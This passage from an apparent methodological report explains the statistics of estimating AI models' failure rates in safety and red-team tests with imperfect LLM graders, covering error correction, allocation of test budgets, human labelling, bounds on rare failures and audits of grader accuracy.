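Here m is the measured rate and n is the number of graded responses. With 1,000 responses, the standard error is 1.5 points in B and 8.1 points in C. To estimate C as precisely as B, the tester would need 27 times as many responses. With 200 responses in C, the corrected rate would be negative about one time in ten.

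### Dividing a thousand attempts

Suppose the tester can make 1,000 more attempts, each producing one response for the grader. The obvious plan is to divide them in proportion to the measured failure rates, which would give A about 19%, B 62% and C 20%.

Survey statisticians have a better rule for estimating an average over several groups, called *Neyman allocation*, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The rule is to sample each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, so a group whose members are nearly all alike needs few samples.

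When a grader supplies the verdicts, the tester should allocate attempts using the standard deviation of the corrected estimate from a single response, √(m(1 − m))/J. This is 0.29 in A, 0.49 in B and 2.55 in C. Because the three categories count equally, attempts are split in proportion to these values, with about 9% going to A, 15% to B and 77% to C.

| How the tester divides 1,000 attempts | A | B | C | Standard error in C | Standard error of the overall rate |
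|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By measured failure rate | 188 | 616 | 196 | 18.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Neyman, without dividing by J | 272 | 451 | 277 | 15.3 points | 5.2 points |
| Equally | 333 | 333 | 333 | 14.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Neyman, with the corrected estimates | 88 | 146 | 766 | 9.2 points | 3.5 points |

Sharing the budget by measured failure rate is the worst of the four methods. Neyman allocation also does worse than an equal split if the tester forgets to divide by J, because the grader passes nearly everything in C and so its verdicts there vary little. Gains in practice can be smaller than in this deliberately lopsided example. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), an approximate version of the rule cut the mean squared error to about 84% of that from uniform sampling, compared with 91% for equal groups.

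Even the best division leaves C poorly measured, with a standard error of 9 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 38%. If people instead labelled 100 randomly chosen responses from C correctly, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 points. Matching that with the grader would take about 4,070 attempts, so one human label gives as much information as about 41 automated grades in C, compared with 1.5 in B.

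If a tester replaced the 766 attempts in C with 100 human labels and kept the 234 attempts in A and B, the standard error of the overall rate would fall from 3.5 to 2.2 points.

A better grader would also help. If its sensitivity in C were 0.50 instead of 0.15, with the same specificity, J would rise to 0.45 and the standard error after 766 attempts would fall from 9.2 to 2.8 points. That grader would be worth using to estimate C's rate even if each attempt cost ten times as much. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends Neyman allocation to this kind of choice, dividing a budget among graders that differ in cost and score variance.

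In C, then, the tester should buy labels or a better grader before more attempts, mainly because she doesn't know the grader's exact error rates. Price alone doesn't settle the choice. Dev and colleagues found automated grading to be very cheap, so 41 automated grades may well cost less than one label. If she knew the error rates exactly, and new responses cost almost nothing, she might sensibly run the 4,070 attempts.

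### When the grader's error rates are uncertain

The calculations so far assume that the tester knows the sensitivity and specificity in each category. In category C, even a small error in the assumed specificity ruins the correction.

Suppose the true rate is 20% in both B and C, and she believes that C's specificity is 0.95. If it is really 0.93, the grader flags 8.6% of responses and she calculates a rate of 36%. If it is really 0.97, the grader flags 5.4% and she calculates 4%. In B, the same two mistakes would give 22% and 18%. More attempts don't reduce this error, because they only make her estimate of the flag rate more precise.

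*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. In terms of failures, the formula is:

variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/g + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/b] / J²

Here t is the corrected failure rate, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad responses that people have labelled. More attempts shrink the first term, but only more labels shrink the other two.

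Suppose people label 100 responses from C and find 20 bad. If the tester uses those labels to estimate the grader's error rates, her corrected rate has a standard error of about 25 points, even with unlimited automated grades. Her standard error is only 4 points if she ignores the grader and reports that 20 of the 100 responses were bad. The labels would show her that the grader is poor, but she shouldn't use the grader to estimate the rate.

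Small sets of labels can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether LLMs recommended items that were missing from a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the estimate of the grader's specificity was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction fails completely if the grader never flags anything, because there is no signal to correct. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

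Part of the cause was that the final check ignored the LLM grader's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader noted suspected bugs in 125, but the check failed a conversation only for a technical breakdown or a broken hard-coded rule. A tester therefore has to measure sensitivity on the final verdict of the whole system, including any software that acts on the grader's output.

Labels for one model's answers may not carry over to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared Gemma 3 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The grader's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so no single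 correction could suit both. A tester who reuses last year's labels to compare a new chatbot with its predecessor risks the same mistake.

Uncertainty also makes the budget harder to divide. Neyman allocation requires each group's standard deviation, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this depends on labels nobody has before the audit. *Position* (2025) suggests estimating the standard deviations from a small pilot sample of each group, then allocating the rest of the budget.

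But small pilots are risky. With 20 pilot attempts in C, there is a 23% chance that the grader flags nothing. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and C gets no further attempts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) notes reports of severe failures when testers use estimates from sparse pilots in the rule. Guaranteeing every category a minimum number of attempts would prevent the worst of these failures.

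### How many labels a grader can save

A grader can still make estimates from the same human labels more precise, without a correction that divides by J. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the share of bad responses that people find in a random sample, then adjusts that share if the grader flagged unusually many or few of the sampled responses.

Suppose people label 100 responses from B and find 24% bad. The grader flags 26% of those responses but only 22% of all the responses in B, so the labelled sample probably contained too many bad ones by chance. The adjusted estimate is:

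24% + weight × (22% − 26%)

With a very large number of automated grades, the weight that minimises the variance is about 0.79 in B, which gives an estimate of 20.8%, but only about 0.25 in C. As J falls towards zero, so does the weight, and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction when people label a random subset. The next table compares the methods for 100 human labels per category and unlimited automated grades. The figures are large-sample approximations and are rough for category A, where 100 labels would include only about two failures.

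| Category | Standard error, human labels alone | Standard error, Rogan-Gladen correction | Standard error, prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 points | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| B | 4.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.3 points |
| C | 4.0 points | 25 points | 4.0 points |

The grader is useful only in B. It is just as sensitive and specific in A, but failures there are so rare that false alarms outnumber them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* checked seven LLM graders on Chatbot Arena comparisons and found none good enough for the paper's correction method to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

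*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how many human labels a grader can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. No unbiased method that treats the grader as a black box can make one human label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, however many responses the grader scores. If the grader is right at least half of the time, but no more often than the graded model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can save at most half of the human labels.

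In a safety test, the model succeeds when its response is good, so the limit of one half applies whenever the grader is wrong at least as often as the model fails. It applies in C, where the grader is wrong 21% of the time and the model fails 20% of the time, and 100 labels are worth only about 103. It also applies in A, where the two rates are 5% and 2%, and 100 labels are worth 129. It doesn't apply in B, where the rates are 6% and 20%, and 100 labels are worth about 306.

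If a model fails once in 1,000 responses, a grader must be right more than 99.9% of the time to save more than half of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues also looked for larger savings on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They note that the theorem's assumptions may not hold when the test is divided into groups, but dividing it also rarely gave a gain of more than a factor of two.

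Another way around the limit is to accept some bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels support. When they grouped responses by the grader's confidence and did this separately for each group, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative.

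Prediction-powered inference requires labels from the same population as the test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the method becomes biased if the labelled responses have a different failure rate from the test responses, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets. In red-teaming, labels from ordinary prompts may satisfy neither condition, because an attack can change both how often the model fails and how often the grader detects a failure. The tester therefore needs labels on responses to the attacks themselves.

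How the tester divides labels between categories matters less than how she divides attempts. If she uses prediction-powered inference with unlimited automated grades, Neyman allocation gives 16% of the human labels to A, 31% to B and 53% to C. That saves about 17% of the labels compared with an equal split. Kim calculates a similar saving, up to 12.9%, for two groups, one where the grader predicts human ratings very well and one where it predicts them very badly. A tester who doesn't yet know where her grader is weak therefore loses little by starting with equal numbers of labels.

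### Finding as many failures as possible

Neyman allocation suits a tester who wants to estimate a rate. If she wants to find failures for the developer to fix, she should look at how many real failures each attempt turns up. If people check every flag and discard the false alarms, they will confirm about 18 failures per 100 attempts in B, 3 in C and 2 in A. B is then the best place to start, and allocating attempts by measured failure rate is less of a mistake than it is when estimating a rate.

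The advantage lasts only until the failures in B begin to repeat. If they fall equally into five kinds, 20 confirmed failures will include an average of 4.9 kinds, and collecting those 20 takes only about 111 attempts. Dividing the attempts by measured rate would give B 616, and the last 500 would find almost nothing new. The tester should keep count of distinct failures and move to another category when new ones become scarce.

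People looking for failures should also read some of the responses that the grader passed. In C, about 18 of every 100 passed responses are bad, compared with 2.6 in B and 0.2 in A. Flagged responses in C contain more failures, at 43 per 100, but the grader can already detect those. An unfamiliar kind of failure is more likely to be among the responses it passed.

### Showing that a severe failure is rare

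A tester may also want evidence that a severe failure, such as usable instructions for a weapon, almost never happens. The best possible result is no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of that result in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the highest p for which this chance is still at least 5%, which is roughly 3/n. If the grader catches every failure, zero failures in 300 attempts therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%.

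If the grader catches only some failures, the bound applies only to the failures it would catch. To bound the true failure rate, the tester has to divide by the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of failures it catches. At a sensitivity of 0.90, zero flags in 300 attempts gives an upper bound of 1.1%. At 0.15, the bound is 6.6%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 2,000 attempts without a flag.

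These figures assume that the grader raises no false alarms, or that people have checked its alarms and dismissed the false ones. A grader with a specificity of 0.95 would raise about 15 false alarms in 300 harmless responses.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, written for a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, such as failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If the grader catches only 15% of failures, a clean result is only about 1.5 times as likely, which is hardly any evidence.

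For rarer failures, a clean result is weak evidence even with a perfect grader. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other, and calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from 100,000 prompts less than doubles the odds in favour of the lower one. She argues that for such categories, developers should look for evidence other than larger benchmarks.

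Attacks can be more informative than ordinary prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 attempts and an acceptable one fails once in 2,000. A high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test, because an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both models can't help the tester tell them apart. The argument also depends on the grader detecting successful attacks.

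Two further problems can make the upper bound misleading. First, the 300 attempts may not be independent. If they are five samples from each of 60 prompts, and the samples for a prompt always succeed or fail together, there are only 60 independent attempts. The bound is then 4.9% with a perfect grader and about 32% at a sensitivity of 0.15. Second, the sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the tester got 0.15 from a grader that caught 3 of 20 labelled failures, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.38. At the lower end, the upper bound on the true rate after zero flags in 300 attempts would be about 31%.

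When the grader raises false alarms and nobody checks them, the tester can't expect zero flags. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this case. The test puts the highest acceptable failure rate into the measured-rate formula, then lowers the resulting limit to allow for uncertainty in both the measured rate and the grader's error rates.

Suppose a tester wants to certify that a model fails less than 10% of the time, with a 5% risk of certifying a model that doesn't meet that limit. She has 10,000 automated grades and 100 human labels, 20 of them for bad responses. With the error rates from B, the grader would flag 13.5% of responses from a model that fails 10% of the time, and allowing for uncertainty lowers the threshold for certification to 9.7%. With the error rates from C, those figures are 6% and 2.1%. Because the grader flags 5% of good responses,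 in C the tester would almost certainly refuse to certify even a model that never failed.

A tester who wants equally strong bounds on a severe failure in every category should divide her attempts in inverse proportion to the grader's sensitivity in each. If the sensitivities are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.15, the third category would get 75% of the attempts. If one failure would do far more harm than the others, she should set a stricter limit for it and give it more attempts. Before running thousands of attempts, she should use planted responses to check that the grader detects that failure.

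## Tests of whether graders rank answers to the same prompt

The grader that missed most failures in category C was hypothetical. Researchers have tested how well real graders rank responses to the same prompt, but nearly always by general quality. In these tests, a higher score means a better response.

Landesberg ran the most detailed test, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each. Two responses came from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with different standing instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The grader, which he identifies as GPT-5, scored each response separately from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Landesberg compared each score with a reference score for the same response.

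| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | How closely the grader's scores follow the reference scores across all responses | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | The same, after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores | 0.27 |
| Tied pairs | Share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that get identical scores | 67% |
| Agreement on untied pairs | How often the grader and the reference prefer the same response when neither has a tie | 68% |
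| Agreement with ties | The same, counting each of the grader's ties as half right | 55% |
| Best response picked | How often the top-scoring response is the best one, with ties broken at random | 31.6% (chance: 25%) |
| Recovery | Share of the possible gain over a random pick that the grader achieves | 21.0% |

Recovery depends on how far a wrong choice scores below the best response. Suppose four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74 and a perfect pick gets 0.90, so the possible gain is about 0.16. A grader whose picks averaged 0.775 would recover about a fifth of that gain.

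### Why the overall correlation misleads

Some prompts draw better responses than others from every model. A grader that notices this will correlate with the reference even if it can't rank the responses to any single prompt. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the grader's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The overall correlation combines the two kinds of agreement:

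overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between-prompt correlation + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is about 0.06, so the grader's ability to rank responses to the same prompt contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If the grader had ranked those responses at random and nothing else had changed, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

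The within-prompt correlation is a better guide to recovery. Landesberg shows that the correlation and recovery are equal if quality and scores are normally distributed and no scores tie. In that case, a response that scores one standard deviation above its prompt's average is, on average, only 0.27 standard deviations above average in quality, so picking the top score achieves 27% of the possible gain. The actual figure was 21%, and Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score.

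The high tie rate suggests that the grader gave most responses one of a few scores. He attributes the ties to the grader using only about 20 distinct values, but in his own simulation of a better grader, rounding to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five lowered it to 40.8%. Twenty levels would be enough if the grader spread its scores across all of them.

### Doubts about the reference labels

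Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset and doesn't say who or what produced them. A remark in his appendix implies that people did, but *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same collection of prompts and Llama responses. In that paper, the reference scores came from GPT-5, and the grader was GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper OpenAI model.

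If Landesberg used the same reference scores, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with its earlier ones. That would be surprising, because its successor GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 on 500 of the prompts. In a separate pilot on 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain, compared with 21% in the main test. Landesberg also reports running GPT-5 at temperature zero, a setting that Landesberg and Narayan found unavailable for that model.

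The main scores may have come from the cheaper grader, GPT-4.1 nano. When Landesberg tested that model against reference scores from GPT-5.2, the overall correlation was 0.49 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, close to the main results, though recovery was only 2%. The published details don't establish which model produced the main scores. The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation is real whichever model did the grading, but the 21% is not a reliable estimate of GPT-5's ability. Neither is the slope of 0.18, which comes from the same scores.

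### Five graders compared

Landesberg also had five other models grade the responses to 500 of the prompts.

| Grader | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Agreement on untied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 77% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 75% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 66% | 24% |
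| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 60% | 19% |

Every grader did worse within prompts than overall. Recovery stayed within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, as the simple theory predicts. GPT-5.2 was far ahead, so weak ranking is not inevitable for LLM graders. But if the reference scores did come from GPT-5, some of that lead may only be due to two related models having similar preferences.

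Measuring agreement only on untied pairs misses most of the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two were about equally accurate when they scored the two responses differently, but Claude gave identical scores to 60% of pairs. If each tie counts as half right, GPT-5.2 agreed with the reference on roughly 70% of pairs and Claude on 61%.

The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of grader. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and recovery from 21% to 67%, but the grader was no better at ranking the original four. Agreement on untied pairs also rose, from 68% to 88%, because most of those pairs were now easy. Four responses form six pairs, of which about two are untied. The bad response adds four more pairs, nearly all untied and easy, so they make up about two thirds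 of the untied pairs.

Curated test sets can also make graders look better than they are. Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 and a recovery of 87% on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

### Paired comparisons

Paired comparison produced much better choices in one of Landesberg's tests. Across 7,000 pairs of responses, he compared the grader's direct choices with those implied by scoring each response separately. With direct choices, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures were raised by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response. If a cheaper model produced the separate scores, switching graders would also account for part of the improvement.

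The advantage disappeared when Landesberg accounted for the computation used and made the task a choice among four responses. Comparing every pair takes six grader calls instead of four, and each call must include two responses.

| Method | Recovery, GPT-4.1 mini (100 prompts) | Recovery, GPT-5 (40 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate scores | 26.2% | 79.8% |
| All six paired comparisons | 12.3% | 68.6% |
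| Four comparisons, intended to match the cost of separate scores | 14.5% | 73.2% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, the six comparisons used 2.4 times as much text as the separate scores and recovered less than half as much of the gain. The samples are small, and four comparisons did better than six with both graders, which suggests that chance accounts for some of these differences.

For GPT-5, the separate scores in the pilot already recovered 80% of the gain, so paired comparison had few ties to break. Its failure with GPT-4.1 mini is harder to explain, since that grader often gave tied scores in the 500-prompt test. Landesberg's explanation is that forcing a choice helps only when the grader's comparisons are accurate enough. Paired comparison is therefore safer for investigating ties than for grading a whole evaluation.

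### Several samples from one model

The main test mixed responses from different models and instructions, but safety testers more often draw several samples from a single model. Only a small pilot by Landesberg sampled responses this way. He drew four responses from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, had GPT-4.1 mini grade them, and used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference.

The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29. The grader gave tied scores to 69% of pairs, picked the best response 27.4% of the time and recovered 2.2% of the possible gain. This test is the closest match to the fraud example, with its five samples per prompt, but it is also the weakest evidence. With 24 prompts, a success rate near 25% has a standard error of about nine percentage points if each pick is either right or wrong, so the grader could be guessing or could be moderately useful.

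A larger test by Landesberg gives a firmer result because it used 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, all objectively marked correct or incorrect. In this test, 70% of the variance in the reference labels lay within prompts, so agreement about which problems were hard could not inflate the overall correlation as much. The grader still ranked answers to the same problem only weakly, with a correlation of 0.30 within prompts, compared with 0.38 overall, and recovery of 30%.

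Landesberg also compared the spread of the grader's scores on each prompt with the spread of the reference scores. The correlation was 0.36, so the grader's spread explained only about 13% of the variation in the reference spread. A tester who assumed that response quality varied most on the prompts where the grader's scores varied most would often be wrong.

The gap between the grader's two highest scores was no better a guide to where reference labels would help. When Landesberg used labels for a quarter of the prompts, favouring those with small gaps, his estimate of the quality of the grader's picks had 1.2 times the variance it had with randomly chosen prompts. Choosing prompts by the true spread would have cut the variance to 0.55 times the random figure, but nobody knows the true spread before labelling.

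### Scores that pile up near the top

Ties occur partly because graders give high scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 graders 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The preferred responses often averaged above 8 on a ten-point scale, but some graders gave the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

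The effect of a finer scale varied greatly between graders. The next table shows how often two of them agreed with preferences from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

| Grader and scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM 2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
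| InternLM 2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With Llama, the finer scale reduced ties by 15.4 percentage points, and 11.1 of those points became correct rankings, with the response GPT-4 preferred scoring higher. With InternLM, it reduced ties by 35.2 points, which split almost evenly between correct and incorrect rankings. InternLM's scores spread out more, but the extra spread contained almost no information about which response GPT-4 preferred.

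Girrbach and colleagues also tried to get finer scores from the graders' internal workings. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, or using the probability that the grader would answer "yes" when asked if a response was good, raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points. The "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they tracked human and GPT-4 ratings less well than the averaged scores. For one grader with unreliable probabilities, a simple statistical model they trained on its internal activations worked better.

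Answers to harder problems are more difficult to rank. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Son, Yang and colleagues tested four LLM graders on 70 research-level maths problems. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by LLMs, of which four were correct and five wrong. The graders scored every solution from 1 to 10, and the researchers repeated the grading 64 times. The top-scoring solution was correct on 61% to 72% of problems, compared with about 50% for a random pick. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.71.

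One grader, Qwen3 235B, scored 90% of the correct LLM solutions above the average for their problem, but also 53% of the wrong ones. About 69% of all the LLM solutions therefore scored above average, which can happen only if most scores are clustered high and a few very low ones pull the average down. Wrong solutions in that cluster are hard to tell from correct ones by score.

The graders also undervalued solutions written by experts. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, was the grader, the expert's solution scored higher than the average wrong solution on only 49% of problems. Son and colleagues suggest this is because experts write tersely, while graders reward length and familiar formatting. As the problems became harder for the grader to solve, the gap between its scores for correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply.

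The researchers got better results by testing solutions indirectly. They gave each solution to a model as a worked example and measured how often the model then solved related problems with known answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.80. On easier, competition-level problems, ordinary grading by a smaller version of the same model worked better.

### Measured regrading noise

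Girrbach and colleagues also measured how much graders' scores vary when they grade the same response repeatedly. Each grader scored every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent graders gave their most common score for a response 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. When most scores lie between 7 and 9, a change of one point can easily reverse a ranking.

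Yagubyan measured noise in paired comparisons using two small, old OpenAI graders, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. For each of 29 tasks, each grader compared the same two good responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the task. The typical task had less disagreement, with a median of 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, but each grader's rate exceeded 20% on eight tasks. The highest rate was 56%; rates above 50% were possible because the graders could also declare a tie.

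Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses in each comparison, so these figures combine regrading noise with any preference for the first or second position.

He calculates that the majority verdict from 11 comparisons would match the majority verdict from 50 with 95% probability on average, and that the most variable tasks need 15. But the two graders' majority verdicts agreed on just 76% of tasks. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases he tested.

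When Landesberg scored each response five times and averaged the scores, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In a simulation, he got most of that accuracy gain by regrading just the top two responses, and only when their scores were close. This took an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

For the maths graders, averaging eight gradings brought the score within about half a point of the 64-grading average. But even after 64 gradings, the graders ranked many wrong solutions above correct ones, so regrading noise can't have been the main problem.

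### Effects of the scoring scale

The numbers at the ends of a scale can change how highly a grader rates the same response. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini grade the same responses on 13 scales, with the same instructions and criteria each time. They then converted all scores to a range from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, the average converted score was 97.4 when the model graded from 0 to 5 but 88.3 when it graded from 0.3 to 0.7.

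Across six test sets, 14.2% of the converted scores differed by more than ten points from the score the same response received on the 0-to-5 scale. Some of these differences are presumably ordinary regrading noise. The effect was larger on tasks that called for judgement than on tasks with a checkable answer.

Scores differed most on scales with awkward endpoints. An average of 16% of scores differed by more than ten points on a scale from 6 to 7, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. This is probably because the grader tends to give round numbers. If it gives an excellent response a 7 instead of a 7.2, the converted score drops from 100 to 80.

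Many testers use a scale from 0 to 1. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, switching the scale from 0–5 to 0–1 changed 28% of the scores by more than ten points and 15% by more than 20. Moving every score by the same amount would keep the ranking the same, but a fixed threshold would flag different responses. If the scores moved by different amounts, the ranking could change too.

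Kim and colleagues extended the comparison to 17 graders. They report that larger and stronger models were generally better at separating good responses from bad ones and less sensitive to the scale. A tester who changes the scale should still use labelled responses to set a new threshold.

### Two statistical models of a grader

The cut-off points that turn a grader's impression into a whole number come from *item response theory*, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Its standard model for rating scales gives the probability that a response scores at least k:

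P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − c)))

Here q is the quality of the response, c is the cut-off for a score of k, and a is how sharply the grader responds to quality near that cut-off.

Suppose two responses have qualities of −1 and +1, and a is 1.5. If the cut-off for a 4 is −2 and the cut-off for a 5 is +2, each response has an 81% chance of getting a 4, so the scores will usually tie even though the grader is sensitive to the difference. Moving the cut-off for a 5 to 0 gives the better response an 82% chance of a 5 and the worse one an 18% chance.

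If *a* were only 0.2, those chances would be 55% and 45%, and changing the cut-offs would not help. When the scale became finer, Llama 70B behaved more like the sensitive grader and InternLM more like the insensitive one.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses this approach to check whether a grader measures consistently when its instructions are reworded. But if q comes only from the grader's scores, it stands for whatever the grader consistently rewards, which may not be quality.

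The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has proposed analysing graders with *generalised linear models*. These relate a score or verdict to several features at once, such as who graded the response, which model wrote it and how long it is. For a grader that flags bad responses, a simple version would be:

log-odds of a flag = baseline for the category + slope for the category × (1 if the response is bad, 0 if good) + effect of length

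The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a flag to the chance of a pass. If length has no effect, the slope is 5.1 for the hypothetical category B, where the grader flags 90% of bad responses and 5% of good ones, and 1.2 for category C, where it flags 15% of bad responses and 5% of good ones. A slope of 0 corresponds to a J of 0.

Fitting one model to all categories lets the tester check whether the grader is really weaker in C or only seems weaker because C's bad responses are shorter. It also gives her an uncertainty range for each slope. Some versions of the model pull the estimates for categories with few labels towards the average, which makes them steadier. This is risky if she is looking for a category where the grader is unusually bad, because if that category has few labels, the model will make the grader look closer to average there than it is.

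### What carries over to safety grading

Landesberg's recovery figures, the generous scores that Girrbach and colleagues found and the noise that Yagubyan measured all come from grading for general quality. None of these experiments measured how well graders recognise harmful responses. Landesberg's instructions reward helpful, accurate and complete answers, so a clear guide to committing fraud could score very well. A safety grader with a different rubric could do better or worse.

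The maths results may also apply to safety tests in which the grader has to judge whether dangerous technical instructions would work. A grader that can't solve a chemistry problem may struggle to spot the error that makes a recipe harmless. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Whichever grader is used, an AUROC calculated from pooled scores can mostly compare responses to different prompts. Suppose that in the fraud example, 20 of the 40 prompts each drew two bad and three good responses, and the other 20 each drew five good ones. Each mixed prompt provides six pairs of one bad and one good response, so only 120 of the 6,400 such pairs, or about 2%, compare responses to the same prompt. To find out whether the grader can tell good from bad responses to the same prompt, a tester should calculate the AUROC from those 120 pairs alone.

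Refusals can inflate a safety grader's results, just as deliberately unhelpful responses inflated Landesberg's, because a refusal is usually easy to tell from full compliance. The tester should therefore also report results for pairs in which both responses engage with the request but only one gives dangerous help.

A correct ranking doesn't guarantee a correct failure rate. Landesberg and Narayan adjusted their cheap grader's scores to match the reference on ordinary responses. When they applied the same adjustment to the deliberately unhelpful responses, the scores were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold that works for ordinary responses could therefore pass many bad responses of an unfamiliar kind, which jailbreaks may produce.

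## Human-labelled audits of safety graders

Several audits have compared safety graders' verdicts with human labels, and they report accuracy from about 50% to above 90%. Much of the difference comes from which responses people labelled.

### A standard collection of harmful responses

HarmBench includes 596 responses that three people each labelled as harmful or harmless. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four graders with the majority label. One was a classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this task. Gao asked the other three, all small, general-purpose open models, whether each response complied with the harmful request.

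Gao reports each grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are bad, and its sensitivity. The other columns can be calculated from those two figures and the true failure rate, which was about 45%.

| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 36% |
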